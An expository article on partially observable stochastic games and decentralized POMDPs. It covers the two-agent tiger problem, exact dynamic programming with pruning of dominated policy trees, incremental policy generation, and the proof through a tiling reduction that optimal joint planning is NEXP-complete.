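# Why optimal play in partially observable stochastic games is intractable, and how approximate solvers cope

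## What a partially observable stochastic game is

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a mathematical model of several decision-makers, called agents, who act step by step in a world whose state none of them fully sees. Each agent receives its own imperfect observations, and the agents' combined actions determine how the world changes and the reward each one receives. Examples include two robots clearing rubbish from an office without a constant radio link, two network nodes that share a channel and lose both messages if they send at the same time, and opponents who each hold information the other lacks.

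Solving such a game means working out, before play starts, what each agent should do after anything it might observe. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first published in 2000) proves that no algorithm does this quickly for every game, even with only two agents who share the same goal. Approximate solvers avoid this limit by giving something up, usually any guarantee of how close their answer is to the best one.

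The model has roots in Harold Kuhn's 1953 work on games with imperfect information. *State Uncertainty*, a textbook chapter on the subject, credits a 2004 paper by Eric Hansen, Daniel Bernstein and Shlomo Zilberstein with bringing the model into artificial intelligence. The chapter calls it a "partially observable Markov game".

### The parts of the model

Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define a POSG by these parts:

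- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a finite set of states, S;
- for each agent i, a finite set of actions; one action from each agent makes up a joint action, a;
- for each agent i, a finite set of private observations; one from each agent makes up a joint observation, o;
- probabilities P(s′, o | s, a), the chance that joint action a in state s leads to state s′ and produces joint observation o;
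- for each agent i, a reward function Rᵢ(s, a), the number that agent earns when the agents take joint action a in state s;
- a starting distribution, b₀, which gives the probability of each state at the outset.

The horizon h is the number of steps in the problem. At each step, all agents choose their actions at the same time, the state changes, and each agent receives only its own component of the joint observation. Many authors split P into a transition probability (which state comes next) and an observation probability (what the agents then observe).

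Agents in this model do not see their rewards. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) explains that a reward can reveal something about the state, and anything an agent learns should be included in its observations so that the planner can account for it. Work on learning agents often relaxes this restriction. For instance, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) lets each agent's policy also depend on its past rewards. The model has no separate mechanism for communication. If one robot can chalk a mark on a board and another can see it, the mark is part of the state, chalking it is an action, and seeing it is an observation.

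A POSG is closely related to the extensive-form game, the model used for poker, in which players move one after another through a tree. In *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods*, Becker and Sunberg (2025) point out that one can rewrite any POSG in that form by treating all the randomness as moves by chance, but that the result is awkward for physical problems, where players act at the same time and receive rewards along the way.

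A POSG with a single agent is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). If several agents share one reward function, it is a decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP), and the agents have the same goal but different information. If there are two agents and their rewards always sum to zero, it is a zero-sum POSG.

### The two-agent tiger problem

The standard small example is Dec-Tiger, a Dec-POMDP introduced in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003). It adapts a single-agent puzzle that *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) had made familiar.

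Two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. The game has two states, tiger left and tiger right, each with initial probability one half. Each agent has three actions: open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Each has two possible observations, hearing the tiger on the left or hearing it on the right. If both agents listen, the tiger stays where it is and each agent independently hears the correct side with probability 0.85.

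If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, each agent hears left or right with equal probability regardless of where the tiger is, and the game continues. An agent that was listening while its partner opened a door cannot tell that anything happened.

Both agents receive the reward in this table:

| Joint action | Tiger left | Tiger right |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
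| Both open left | −50 | +20 |
| Both open right | +20 | −50 |
| One opens left, the other opens right | −100 | −100 |
| One listens, the other opens left | −101 | +9 |
| One listens, the other opens right | +9 | −101 |

Each agent loses one point when it listens. Opening the treasure door together earns twice the reward of one agent opening it alone, and opening the tiger door together brings half the penalty. The worst outcome is for one agent to open the tiger door while the other listens, and the second worst is for them to open different doors. The payoffs therefore favor acting alike, but each agent has only what it hears itself to go on.

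### Policies and their value

An agent's observation history is everything it has observed so far. A policy for that agent is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation history. A policy tree represents this rule with an action at each node and a branch for each observation that may follow. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent.

An agent following a deterministic policy doesn't need to remember its own actions, because it can reconstruct them from the policy and its observations. If it chooses partly at random, it has to remember its actions as well as its observations. Every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy in which no agent randomises, so a team can play optimally without randomness. Opponents often need to randomise, because a predictable player is easy to exploit.

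Nair and colleagues stress that planning is centralized and execution is distributed. A central planner computes the whole joint policy beforehand and gives each agent its part, so during play the agents know each other's policies but not each other's observations.

The value of a joint policy π is the total reward it earns on average:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁) | b₀, π ]

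The average covers every way the game could unfold when it starts from b₀ and the agents follow π. If the agents have different rewards, each has its own value, calculated with Rᵢ in place of R. Problems without a final step usually discount later rewards to keep the total finite.

In Dec-Tiger, the optimal policy depends on the horizon. With two steps, the best joint policy is for both agents to listen twice, for a value of −4. With three steps, Oliehoek and Amato give an optimal policy in which both agents listen twice, and each then opens a door only if it heard the tiger behind the other door both times. This policy has a value of about 5.19. With four steps, the optimal policy in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) has each agent keep listening after two matching sounds and open a door only after three, for a value of about 4.80. Following the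 three-step policy and then listening once would have a value of only 3.19.

### What counts as a solution

In a Dec-POMDP, all agents receive the same reward, so they rank joint policies the same way. An optimal joint policy π* is one with the highest value. A joint policy is ε-optimal if its value is at least V(π*) − ε.

In a zero-sum POSG, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the natural target for each player is a maximin policy, which maximises the player's worst-case expected payoff over all opponent policies. If the horizon is finite and both players may randomise, the highest expected payoff one player can guarantee itself equals the lowest to which the other can limit it, and this payoff is the value of the game.

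With other reward functions, there is in general no single objective to maximise, because a joint policy that suits one agent may be bad for another. We can still define an agent's best response, which is a policy that does best for that agent when the others' policies are held fixed. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, when each agent's policy is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. A game can have many equilibria, and different agents can prefer different ones. Oliehoek and Amato note that one would like an equilibrium that no other outcome beats for every agent, but that there is no clear way to single out the best.

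In a team, an optimal joint policy is always an equilibrium, because no agent can raise the shared value above its maximum, but an equilibrium may not be optimal. Suppose that in one step of Dec-Tiger both agents open the right-hand door without listening. Their average reward is −15. If one agent listened instead, the average would fall to −46, and if one opened the left-hand door, it would fall to −100. Neither agent can do better by changing its action alone, so this is an equilibrium, although both listening would give −2. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves that the gap between a team's worst equilibrium and its optimum has no upper limit.

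### Belief, and why it fails for several agents

A single agent in a POMDP can tidy its history away. It keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states given what it has observed, and updates it with Bayes' rule after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · P(s′, o | s, a) / Pr(o | b, a)

The denominator is the overall probability of the observation and makes the new beliefs add up to one. In the tiger corridor, a single agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. This belief rises to 0.85 after the agent hears the tiger on the left, and to about 0.97 after it hears it there again. If the second sound comes from the right instead, the belief returns to 0.5, as if the agent had heard nothing. For a single agent, the belief contains everything in the history that matters for the future, so a policy can map beliefs to actions.

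With a second agent, an agent's belief about where the tiger is no longer determines its best action. Suppose both agents listen once, and agent 1 hears the tiger on the left with one step remaining. Its belief that the tiger is on the left is now 0.85. If its partner is going to listen, agent 1 should also listen, for a reward of −2, because opening the right door alone has an expected reward of −7.5. If its partner is going to open the right door regardless of what it heard, agent 1 should open it too, for an expected reward of +9.5, compared with −7.5 for listening.

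The belief of 0.85 is correct only if the partner listened. If the partner had opened a door, the tiger would have moved at random, the sound would have been uninformative, and the correct belief would be 0.5. Agent 1 cannot tell from its own experience which of these happened. Becker and Sunberg make the general point that nobody can calculate an agent's belief about the state without first knowing the other agents' policies, which are what the solver is trying to find.

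So agent 1 needs probabilities for the tiger's position and for what its partner heard. After one round of listening, and given that agent 1 heard left, they are:

| | Partner heard left | Partner heard right |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger left | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| Tiger right | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

Each entry is the probability of the tiger's position, 0.85 or 0.15, times the probability that the partner heard that column's side given that position. Summing each column gives a probability of 0.745 that the partner heard the same side as agent 1 and 0.255 that it heard the other side. Agent 1 cannot tell which happened, and in the second case its partner believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the right.

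The agents lose reward because they can't share what they hear. Suppose the partner's rule is to open the door opposite the one where it heard the tiger. If agent 1 follows the same rule, the average reward is about −12.2, mostly because the agents open different doors about a quarter of the time. If they could tell each other what they had heard, they would open a door together when they agreed and listen again when they didn't, for an average of about +12.8. Without that exchange, the best they can do is listen, for −2.

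The penalty for such disagreement can determine whether private information is useful. Garrido-Merchán analyzes a one-step relative of Dec-Tiger in which two rescuers each get a signal, correct with probability 0.8, about which of two doors hides a victim. They score 10 if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. If the penalty for splitting up is 20, the best joint policy ignores the signals and always sends both to the same door, for an average score of 0. If the penalty is 2 and the signals are just as accurate, both should follow their signals, for an average of 5.36.

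The table above is a first step toward solving this problem. Nair and colleagues showed that once the partner's policy is fixed, an agent faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the world's state together with the partner's observation history. Finding a best response is then a single-agent problem, though a large one, because the number of histories the partner might have grows with every step. This does not determine what the partner's policy should be, because the partner has to reason about agent 1 in the same way. An agent that tries to model this directly ends up with beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, and so on. The interactive POMDP, a related model by Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi, stops this regress at a chosen depth.

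A central planner that knows the whole problem can avoid the regress by choosing all the agents' policies together. As far as anyone knows, though, it cannot replace an agent's observation history with something as compact as a POMDP belief without risking a worse plan. The agents' policies therefore have to assign actions to entire observation histories, and the number of such policies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon.

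## Exact dynamic programming and why it runs out of memory

The most direct way to solve a Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon is to list every joint policy, compute the value of each and take the best. The length of that list depends on how many policy trees each agent has. A tree for h steps has one node at the first step, |O| nodes at the second, |O|² at the third and so on, where |O| is the number of observations the agent can receive. Each node can hold any of the agent's |A| actions, so the number of trees is

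|A|^(1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|^(h−1))

In Dec-Tiger, with three actions and two observations, this gives:

| Horizon | Trees per agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |

A computer that evaluated a million joint policies a second would finish horizon 3 in five seconds and horizon 4 in about six and a half years. Adding hidden states makes each joint policy slower to evaluate but does not increase the number of policies.

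The 2004 algorithm of Bernstein and colleagues was the first exact dynamic programming method for POSGs. Dynamic programming solves short versions of a problem first and uses the results to solve longer ones. The algorithm discards bad policy trees while they are still short, before they are extended into many longer trees.

### Building trees from the last step backwards

At the last step an agent has one action left to choose, so its one-step trees are just its actions. The algorithm starts with these and lengthens them by adding a new first step, in an operation called a backup. To make a two-step tree, it picks an action for the root and attaches a one-step tree to each observation that may follow. To make a three-step tree, it does the same with two-step trees. If Q trees are available, a backup creates

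|A| × Q^|O|

new ones, because there are Q choices for each observation. Without any pruning, Dec-Tiger goes from 3 trees to 3 × 3² = 27, then to 3 × 27² = 2,187, and so on up the table. Every tree that the algorithm removes at one length lowers Q for the next backup, and the backup then raises that saving to the power |O|.

Before it can remove anything, the algorithm has to evaluate the new trees. In a single-agent POMDP the value of a tree depends only on the hidden state, so a list with one number per state describes it completely. With several agents it also depends on what the others are about to do. The algorithm therefore computes a value for each combination of a hidden state s and a set of trees q, one tree per agent:

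Vᵢ(s, q) = Rᵢ(s, a) + Σ P(s′, o | s, a) · Vᵢ(s′, q[o])

Here a is the joint action at the roots of the trees, the sum runs over all next states s′ and joint observations o, and q[o] is the set of subtrees the agents move to after o. The last term is already known from the previous round, so each new value takes one evaluation of the formula.

In one two-step Dec-Tiger tree, an agent listens and then opens the door opposite the sound. With the tiger on the left, this tree has a value of about −14.2 if the partner follows the same tree and −9.5 if the partner listens twice. A full description of the tree's value requires 54 such numbers, one for each combination of the two tiger positions and 27 partner trees.

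### Removing dominated trees

An agent can discard a tree if, for every belief it could hold, some other tree is at least as good. Here a belief assigns a probability x(s, q₂) to every pair of a hidden state s and a tree q₂ that the partner may follow. (With more than two agents, q₂ stands for a combination of the others' trees.) By including the partner's plan in the belief, Bernstein and colleagues get around the lack of an ordinary belief over states in games with several agents.

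To test agent 1's tree q₁, the algorithm looks for a belief at which q₁ beats all of the agent's other trees, by as wide a margin ε as possible. This is a linear program, meaning that both the quantity to maximise and the constraints are linear, and standard software solves such problems efficiently:

- maximise ε
- subject to Σ x(s, q₂) · V₁(s, q₁, q₂) ≥ Σ x(s, q₂) · V₁(s, q̂₁, q₂) + ε, for every other tree q̂₁ of agent 1
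- Σ x(s, q₂) = 1, and every x(s, q₂) ≥ 0

The sums run over all states and all of the partner's trees. If the largest possible ε is zero or less, q₁ is not strictly best at any belief, so the algorithm deletes it.

Linear programming theory shows that this test is equivalent to a second one, in which the algorithm can delete q₁ if some random mixture of the agent's other trees earns at least as much as q₁ in every state and against every partner tree. Game theorists say that such a mixture "very weakly dominates" q₁, where "very" means that a tie everywhere is enough.

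Such ties occur in Dec-Tiger. Suppose agent 1 opens the left door, then opens it again if it hears the tiger on the left but listens if it hears it on the right. After anyone opens a door, the agent is equally likely to hear the tiger on either side, wherever the tiger is. This two-step tree therefore earns exactly the same in every case as an even mixture of "open left, then open left" and "open left, then listen", so the algorithm deletes it. For the same reason, it deletes six of the nine trees that begin by opening left, including this one, and six of the nine that begin by opening right. That leaves 15 of the 27 two-step trees, so the next backup creates 3 × 15² = 675 three-step trees instead of 2,187.

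The other 15 all survive, including the seemingly absurd "listen, then open the door the sound came from". This is the best tree when agent 1 gives probability one half to "the tiger is on the left, and my partner will listen and then open left", and one half to the mirror image on the right. The partner is then certain to open the tiger's door, so agent 1 does least badly by opening the same door, and the sound is its best clue to which one that is. At the second step this earns −57.5 on average, compared with −92.5 for opening the door opposite the sound and −101 for listening again. No sensible partner would play that way, but the partner's trees are still candidates too, and the test has to allow for any mixture of them. Many of the trees the algorithm stores are useful only in situations like this one.

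Deleting one agent's tree may allow the algorithm to delete another agent's tree that was worth keeping only as a reply to it. The algorithm therefore cycles through the agents until a full pass removes nothing, and then carries out the next backup. Bernstein and colleagues point out that different orders of deletion can leave different sets of trees.

### What the algorithm guarantees

Deleting a very weakly dominated short tree rules out every longer tree that contains it, and this can be shown to be safe. If some mixture very weakly dominates the short tree, replacing it with that mixture wherever it occurs in a longer tree gives a plan that chooses partly at random. This plan earns at least as much as the original from any starting point and against any behaviour by the others. Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that an agent which remembers its past can achieve the same result by drawing one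 complete deterministic tree at random before play begins, so the longer tree is also very weakly dominated. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that their algorithm has the same effect as listing all the full-length trees and repeatedly eliminating very weakly dominated ones, without ever building the full list.

For a team with a shared reward, this pruning preserves at least one optimal joint policy. If an optimal joint policy uses a deleted tree, the mixture that dominates that tree does at least as well with the same partners, so at least one tree in the mixture does too. At the final horizon, the algorithm evaluates the surviving combinations from the starting distribution b₀ and takes the best. The pruning test covers all states, so the surviving trees include an optimal joint policy for every possible b₀, and one run is enough for all of them.

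When the players' rewards differ, the algorithm leaves a smaller game that still needs solving. The chapter *State Uncertainty* treats each surviving tree as a single move in a one-shot game and computes a Nash equilibrium. According to the chapter, the procedure takes as much computation as expanding every tree in the worst case.

The smaller game may also lack some of the original game's equilibria. In a one-step game where agent 1 always earns 0, and agent 2 earns 10 if agent 1 goes left and 0 if it goes right, agent 1's two actions tie in every case. Each therefore very weakly dominates the other, and the algorithm deletes whichever it tests first. If it deletes "left", it removes every equilibrium in which agent 2 earns 10. This can't happen in a team, because all agents receive the same payoff, so actions that tie for one agent also tie for the others.

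Deleting a tree only when a mixture is strictly better in every case doesn't solve this problem when trees are built from the end, as Bernstein and colleagues explain. A player's plan may include a threat, such as a reply that would hurt both sides if the opponent made a certain move. On its own, the reply is strictly worse than the alternatives. But if the opponent never makes the move, the reply doesn't affect the payoff, so the plan as a whole isn't strictly dominated. An algorithm that starts from the last step would consider the reply first and delete it, and the whole plan with it. In 2004, Bernstein and colleagues left open whether dynamic programming could prune by this stricter standard.

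### Where the memory goes

Bernstein and colleagues tested the algorithm on a shared radio channel. Two network nodes each have a buffer that holds one message, and at each step they each decide whether to send. If exactly one sends, the message gets through and the team earns a reward of 1, but if both send, the messages collide. Each node then gets a noisy signal of whether a message got through. After a successful transmission, the first node's buffer refills with probability 0.9 and the second's with probability 0.1. The problem has five states, and each node has two actions and two observations.

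On a machine with 2 gigabytes of memory, the new algorithm completed horizon 4, while a brute-force version that builds the same trees and never deletes any completed only horizon 3. At horizon 4, the new algorithm found a plan worth 3.89 when both buffers start full. The most any plan could earn in four steps is 4.

Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, give the number of trees the algorithm kept at each horizon. In the table below, the third column applies the growth formula to the trees kept in the row above:

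| Horizon | All possible trees per agent | Trees the backup creates | Trees kept after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 128 | 72 | 20 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 800 | 300 |
| 5 | 2,147,483,648 | 180,000 | out of memory |

At horizon 4 the algorithm kept less than 1% of the possible trees, and that bought it one more step than brute force.

The trees themselves take up little memory, but the algorithm also needs a value for every state and every pair of trees. At horizon 4 that is 5 × 800², or 3.2 million numbers. At horizon 5 it is 5 × 180,000², or 162 billion, which would take more than a terabyte at eight bytes each. All of these values have to exist before the first linear program can run. Seuken and Zilberstein put the backup at 2 × 300⁴, or more than 16 billion vectors, but the exponent should be the number of observations, which is two here. Each agent therefore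 has 2 × 300² = 180,000 trees, and only the pairs of trees number in the billions. Their conclusion that the algorithm runs out of memory long before it runs out of time still holds.

The algorithm also has to store more than single-agent dynamic programming does. A POMDP solver can discard the trees and keep only their values, because an agent that tracks its belief can find the best action as it goes by looking one step ahead. Bernstein and colleagues had no equivalent for several agents, so their algorithm keeps the trees as well, though it can save some space where trees share subtrees.

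*Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2014) reports that the channel problem has special properties that make it much easier to solve than it appears. Problems with more observations are far harder for dynamic programming, because the number of trees each backup creates grows exponentially with the number of observations. With 8 surviving trees, four actions and five observations, one backup creates 4 × 8⁵ = 131,072 trees per agent.

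### Building only the trees an agent could use

Pruning deletes most of the trees that an exhaustive backup builds. For single-agent problems, researchers had already found ways to prune during the backup instead of after it. These methods don't transfer directly to multi-agent problems, because testing one agent's new trees requires their values against all the other agents' new trees, which the backup hasn't yet built.

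Amato, Dibangoye and Zilberstein (2009), in *Incremental Policy Generation for Finite-Horizon DEC-POMDPs*, avoid this problem by using what an agent can infer about the state from its own experience. Suppose a robot's sensor detects walls without error. If the robot detects a wall on its right, it can rule out every position without a wall there, whatever its partner did. Its plan for what to do next then only needs to be good in the remaining positions.

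For each agent, the method works as follows:

1. Take one action a and one observation o, and find every state that could hold after them, allowing the other agents any action.
2. From the existing trees, keep those that are best for some belief over these states and the other agents' existing trees. The test is the same linear program as before, but smaller, since it leaves out the impossible states and uses the shorter trees.
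3. Once this is done for every observation, build all the trees that start with a and continue, after each observation, with one of the trees kept for it.
4. Repeat for every action, pool the results, and prune them as in the 2004 algorithm.

The number of trees that start with action a is now the product of the numbers of trees kept for each observation. If an agent has three trees and two observations, an exhaustive backup makes 3 × 3 = 9 trees for each action. If all three trees are useful after the first observation but only one is after the second, the new method makes 3 × 1 = 3.

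The result is still optimal, because any longer tree containing a subtree that step 2 leaves out would have failed the later test anyway. Such a subtree is no better than some mixture of the other subtrees in every state where the agent might use it.

A planner that knows the starting distribution can narrow the states further by finding which ones an agent could have reached after each history of its own actions and observations. The resulting plan is optimal only for that starting distribution. The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, so Amato and colleagues used this information only for the first half of the plan in their experiments.

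They gave each dynamic programming method 2 gigabytes of memory and two hours on three problems: two robots that have to meet in one of two corners of a 3 × 3 grid, two agents that push boxes, and two Mars rovers. The longest horizons each method solved were:

| Problem | Actions per agent | Observations per agent | 2004 algorithm | Incremental generation | Incremental generation, known start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
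| Meeting in a grid | 5 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Box pushing | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Mars rovers | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Incremental generation reduces the number of trees much more than it extends the horizon. In box pushing at horizon 3, where an exhaustive backup would create 131,072 trees per agent, it built 320 for one agent and 256 for the other in about 19 minutes. With a known start, it built 6 for each in six seconds. In the grid problem at horizon 3, an exhaustive backup would create 5 × 5⁹ trees per agent, nearly 10 million, while incremental generation built 5.

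Two steps later, though, the same method had 25,960 trees in the grid problem and ran out of resources while pruning them. Given the starting point, it had only 148 trees and finished in ten minutes. In the rover problem, which has 256 states and eight observations, a method that searches forward from the start reached horizon 4, two steps further than dynamic programming.

The approach helps more when an agent's observations rule out more possibilities. In Dec-Tiger, the tiger could still be on either side after an agent listens, so every surviving tree remains useful and the analysis removes none. Later solvers reached much longer horizons by keeping only a fixed number of trees at each step, but they no longer guarantee an optimal answer.

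The number of values to store also grows with the number of agents, because each tree needs a value against every combination of the others' trees. With twelve agents and eight trees each, every tree needs a value, in every state, against 8¹¹ combinations, or about 8.6 billion. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) adapts the 2004 algorithm to teams whose members are interchangeable, so that only the number of agents following each tree matters. This reduces the number of combinations in the example to 31,824. For a fixed number of groups of interchangeable agents, the computation needed to evaluate a policy then grows polynomially with the size of the team, but the growth with the horizon remains.

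## The proof that optimal joint planning has no fast algorithm

The number of policy trees grows too quickly for any method that lists them or builds them up, but that doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that does neither. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no algorithm is fast on every Dec-POMDP by showing how to translate a problem proven to have no fast algorithm into a planning problem for two agents.

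### Complexity classes and the single agent

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how much time or memory a computer needs as the input grows. To make planning a yes-or-no problem, we add a threshold K to the input and ask whether some policy earns at least K on average. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the input's length. For a problem in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take longer. PSPACE contains the problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. EXP allows exponential time. NEXP is like NP, except that checking may take exponential time, so a proposed solution may be exponentially long. Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is hard for a class if we can quickly translate every problem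 in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis classified the single-agent problems in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). If the agent sees the state, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which is P-complete and so solvable in polynomial time. If the agent observes nothing, the problem is NP-complete. If it observes the state only partially, the problem is a POMDP, which is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is finite. Most researchers take this to mean that POMDPs have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ.

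A POMDP policy tree can be enormous, but a computer needs little memory to find the value of the best one. It can work through the histories one branch at a time, try each action, keep the best total and reuse the memory for the next branch. This works because the best action after one history does not depend on what the agent would have done after a different one, which is no longer true with two agents.

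### Guessing a plan and checking it

The 2000 theorem states that deciding whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with a value of at least K is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents, two or more. The result assumes that the horizon is smaller than the number of states.

The easier half of the proof shows that the problem is in NEXP. A proposed solution is a joint policy, written as a table with an action for every observation history of every agent. Because the horizon is smaller than the number of states, the table is at most exponentially long. With the policies fixed, an observer who sees all the agents' observations can check the solution by computing a belief for every sequence of joint observations, as in a POMDP, and adding up the expected rewards. There are exponentially many sequences, so the check takes exponential time.

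In Dec-Tiger with four steps, checking one joint policy means going through 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 sequences of joint observations. The problem is hard because there are so many joint policies to check.

### A tiling puzzle turned into a game

For the other half of the proof, Bernstein and colleagues start from TILING, a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. The input gives a set of tile types, the pairs that may sit side by side, the pairs that may sit one above the other, and the width n of a square grid. The question is whether tiles of these types can fill the grid with a given type, t₀, in the upper left corner and only permitted pairs as neighbours. Because the input gives n in binary, 11 digits are enough to specify a 1,024 × 1,024 grid, which takes more than a million tiles to fill.

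The proof turns any such puzzle into a Dec-POMDP for two agents. First, the game draws two grid positions at random, one bit at a time, which takes 4 log₂ n steps. Agent 1 sees only the bits of the first position and agent 2 only the bits of the second. Neither has anything to decide during these steps, and the reward is zero. Each agent then names a tile type for the position it saw. The team receives 0 if all of these conditions hold, and −1 otherwise:

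- If the two positions are the same, the agents named the same type.
- If agent 1's position is the upper left corner, agent 1 named t₀.
- If agent 1's position is directly to the left of agent 2's, the two types may sit side by side in that order.
- If agent 1's position is directly above agent 2's, the two types may sit one above the other in that order.

The game has to track how the positions relate, but it cannot store them in its state, because there are n⁴ pairs of positions and a translation that created a state for each would take exponential time. Instead, the state holds the latest bit, a count of the bits so far and a few small records that change as bits arrive. To test whether the positions are equal, it is enough to record whether any pair of corresponding bits has differed.

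Checking whether two positions are adjacent takes a little more care. Adding one to a binary number turns the ones at its right-hand end into zeros, turns the next zero into a one and leaves the other bits unchanged. The game therefore draws the bits of the two column numbers from last to first, alternating between the positions, and then does the same for the row numbers.

Suppose the positions on a 4 × 4 grid are column 1, row 2 and column 2, row 2, counting from zero. The column numbers are 01 and 10 in binary, so their bits arrive as the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is the pattern for adding one. The row bits arrive as (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the rows match. The state now records that the first position is directly to the left of the second, but no longer contains either position. The number of states grows only as a power of log n, so a computer can write out the whole game in polynomial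 time.

### Why a reward of zero requires a consistent tiling

If the puzzle has a solution, the agents can agree on it before play begins. Each agent then names the tile that the solution places at its own position, so every condition holds and the reward is always zero.

Conversely, suppose some joint policy has an average reward of zero. No reward is positive, and every pair of positions has a nonzero chance of coming up, so the policy must earn zero on every pair. Each agent's policy is a table that assigns a tile type to every position. The two tables must be identical, because the agents sometimes get the same position. The other conditions then guarantee that this table has t₀ in the corner and only permitted neighbours, so it solves the puzzle. The game therefore has a joint policy worth at least zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

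A small unsolvable puzzle shows what separating the agents contributes. It has a 4 × 4 grid and two tile types, A and B, with A in the corner. Any vertical pairing is allowed, but the only pair allowed side by side is A on the left and B on the right. No row can satisfy this, because its second tile would have to be B to follow the first and A to precede the third.

A single controller who saw both positions would still earn zero every time, by answering A and B when agent 1's position is directly to the left of agent 2's and A twice otherwise. Two agents who each see only one position must fail on at least one of three pairs in every row: first column with second, second column with third, or the second column drawn for both agents. That makes at least 4 failures among the 256 possible pairs of positions, so no joint policy is worth more than −1/64. The agents reach that value if both answer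 A, B, A, B along each row.

The tile that agent 1 names at one position has to fit the tiles that agent 2 would name at the neighbouring positions. Those tiles have to fit the ones that agent 1 would name at their own neighbouring positions, and so on across the grid. Because these choices depend on one another, an algorithm cannot choose the action for one history at a time, as it can for a POMDP.

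The rest of the game is simple, since the observations are noise-free, the agents' actions don't affect the positions, and each agent makes only one decision. In the journal version of the paper, Bernstein and colleagues connect the result to earlier work on interrogation. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund had shown in 1991 that an interrogator with little computing power can verify the answer to any NEXP problem by questioning two all-knowing witnesses who cannot confer.

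The table gives the size of the game for three grids and three tile types:

| Grid | Steps to draw the positions | Entries in each agent's table | Possible tables per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 8 | 16 | 3¹⁶ = 43,046,721 |
| 32 × 32 | 20 | 1,024 | a number with 489 digits |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 40 | 1,048,576 | a number with about 500,000 digits |

The number of steps rises fivefold from the smallest grid to the largest, while the number of entries rises 65,536-fold. Even on the 4 × 4 grid, the two agents have about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ joint policies.

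### What is certain and what is only likely

Complexity theorists have proved that P and EXP differ, and EXP lies inside NEXP, so P and NEXP differ too. If a polynomial-time algorithm could solve every Dec-POMDP, translating TILING puzzles into games would give a polynomial-time algorithm for TILING, and through TILING for everything in NEXP, so no such algorithm can exist. Unlike the corresponding belief about POMDPs, this conclusion does not depend on an unproved assumption.

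The amount of time the problem needs is less certain. Bernstein and colleagues wrote in 2000 that any algorithm will "most likely" take doubly exponential time in the worst case. In the journal version, they claim more cautiously that if EXP and NEXP differ, the worst-case time must grow faster than 2^p(n) for every polynomial p, where n is the length of the input. A running time between those bounds and doubly exponential, such as 2^(n^(log n)), would still be possible.

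Nobody has proved that EXP and NEXP differ, though most specialists expect that they do. A proof would also show that P and NP differ. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow describes P versus NP as the biggest open question in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P is not NP at 96%. Confidence that EXP is not NEXP should be no higher, since that is the stronger claim.

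The doubly exponential estimate comes from the obvious way to solve a NEXP problem, which is to try every possible solution. If checking one solution takes T steps, trying them all takes about 2ᵀ steps, and T is itself exponential in the size of the problem.

In October 2026, OpenAI improved on this when it refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve 3-SAT, a basic NP problem. An earlier post by Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), explains that Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed a consequence for the search, which is that its exponent can be reduced from T to roughly T/√(log T). If T is 2ᵐ, the exponent falls from 2ᵐ to about 2ᵐ/√m, ignoring factors that grow more slowly, so the running time is still doubly exponential in m.

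The theorem is about the hardest Dec-POMDPs, and many others are easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify restricted classes whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to P. The theorem is also about finding the best joint policy, so it leaves open how hard it is to find an equilibrium, which may be much worse than the best policy. The tiling game alone doesn't show that a good approximation is hard to find, because on the largest grid in the table, failing on one pair of positions lowers the team's average score by only 1/2⁴⁰, about a trillionth of a point. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a separate proof, by Rabinovich and colleagues in 2003, that approximation is hard too.

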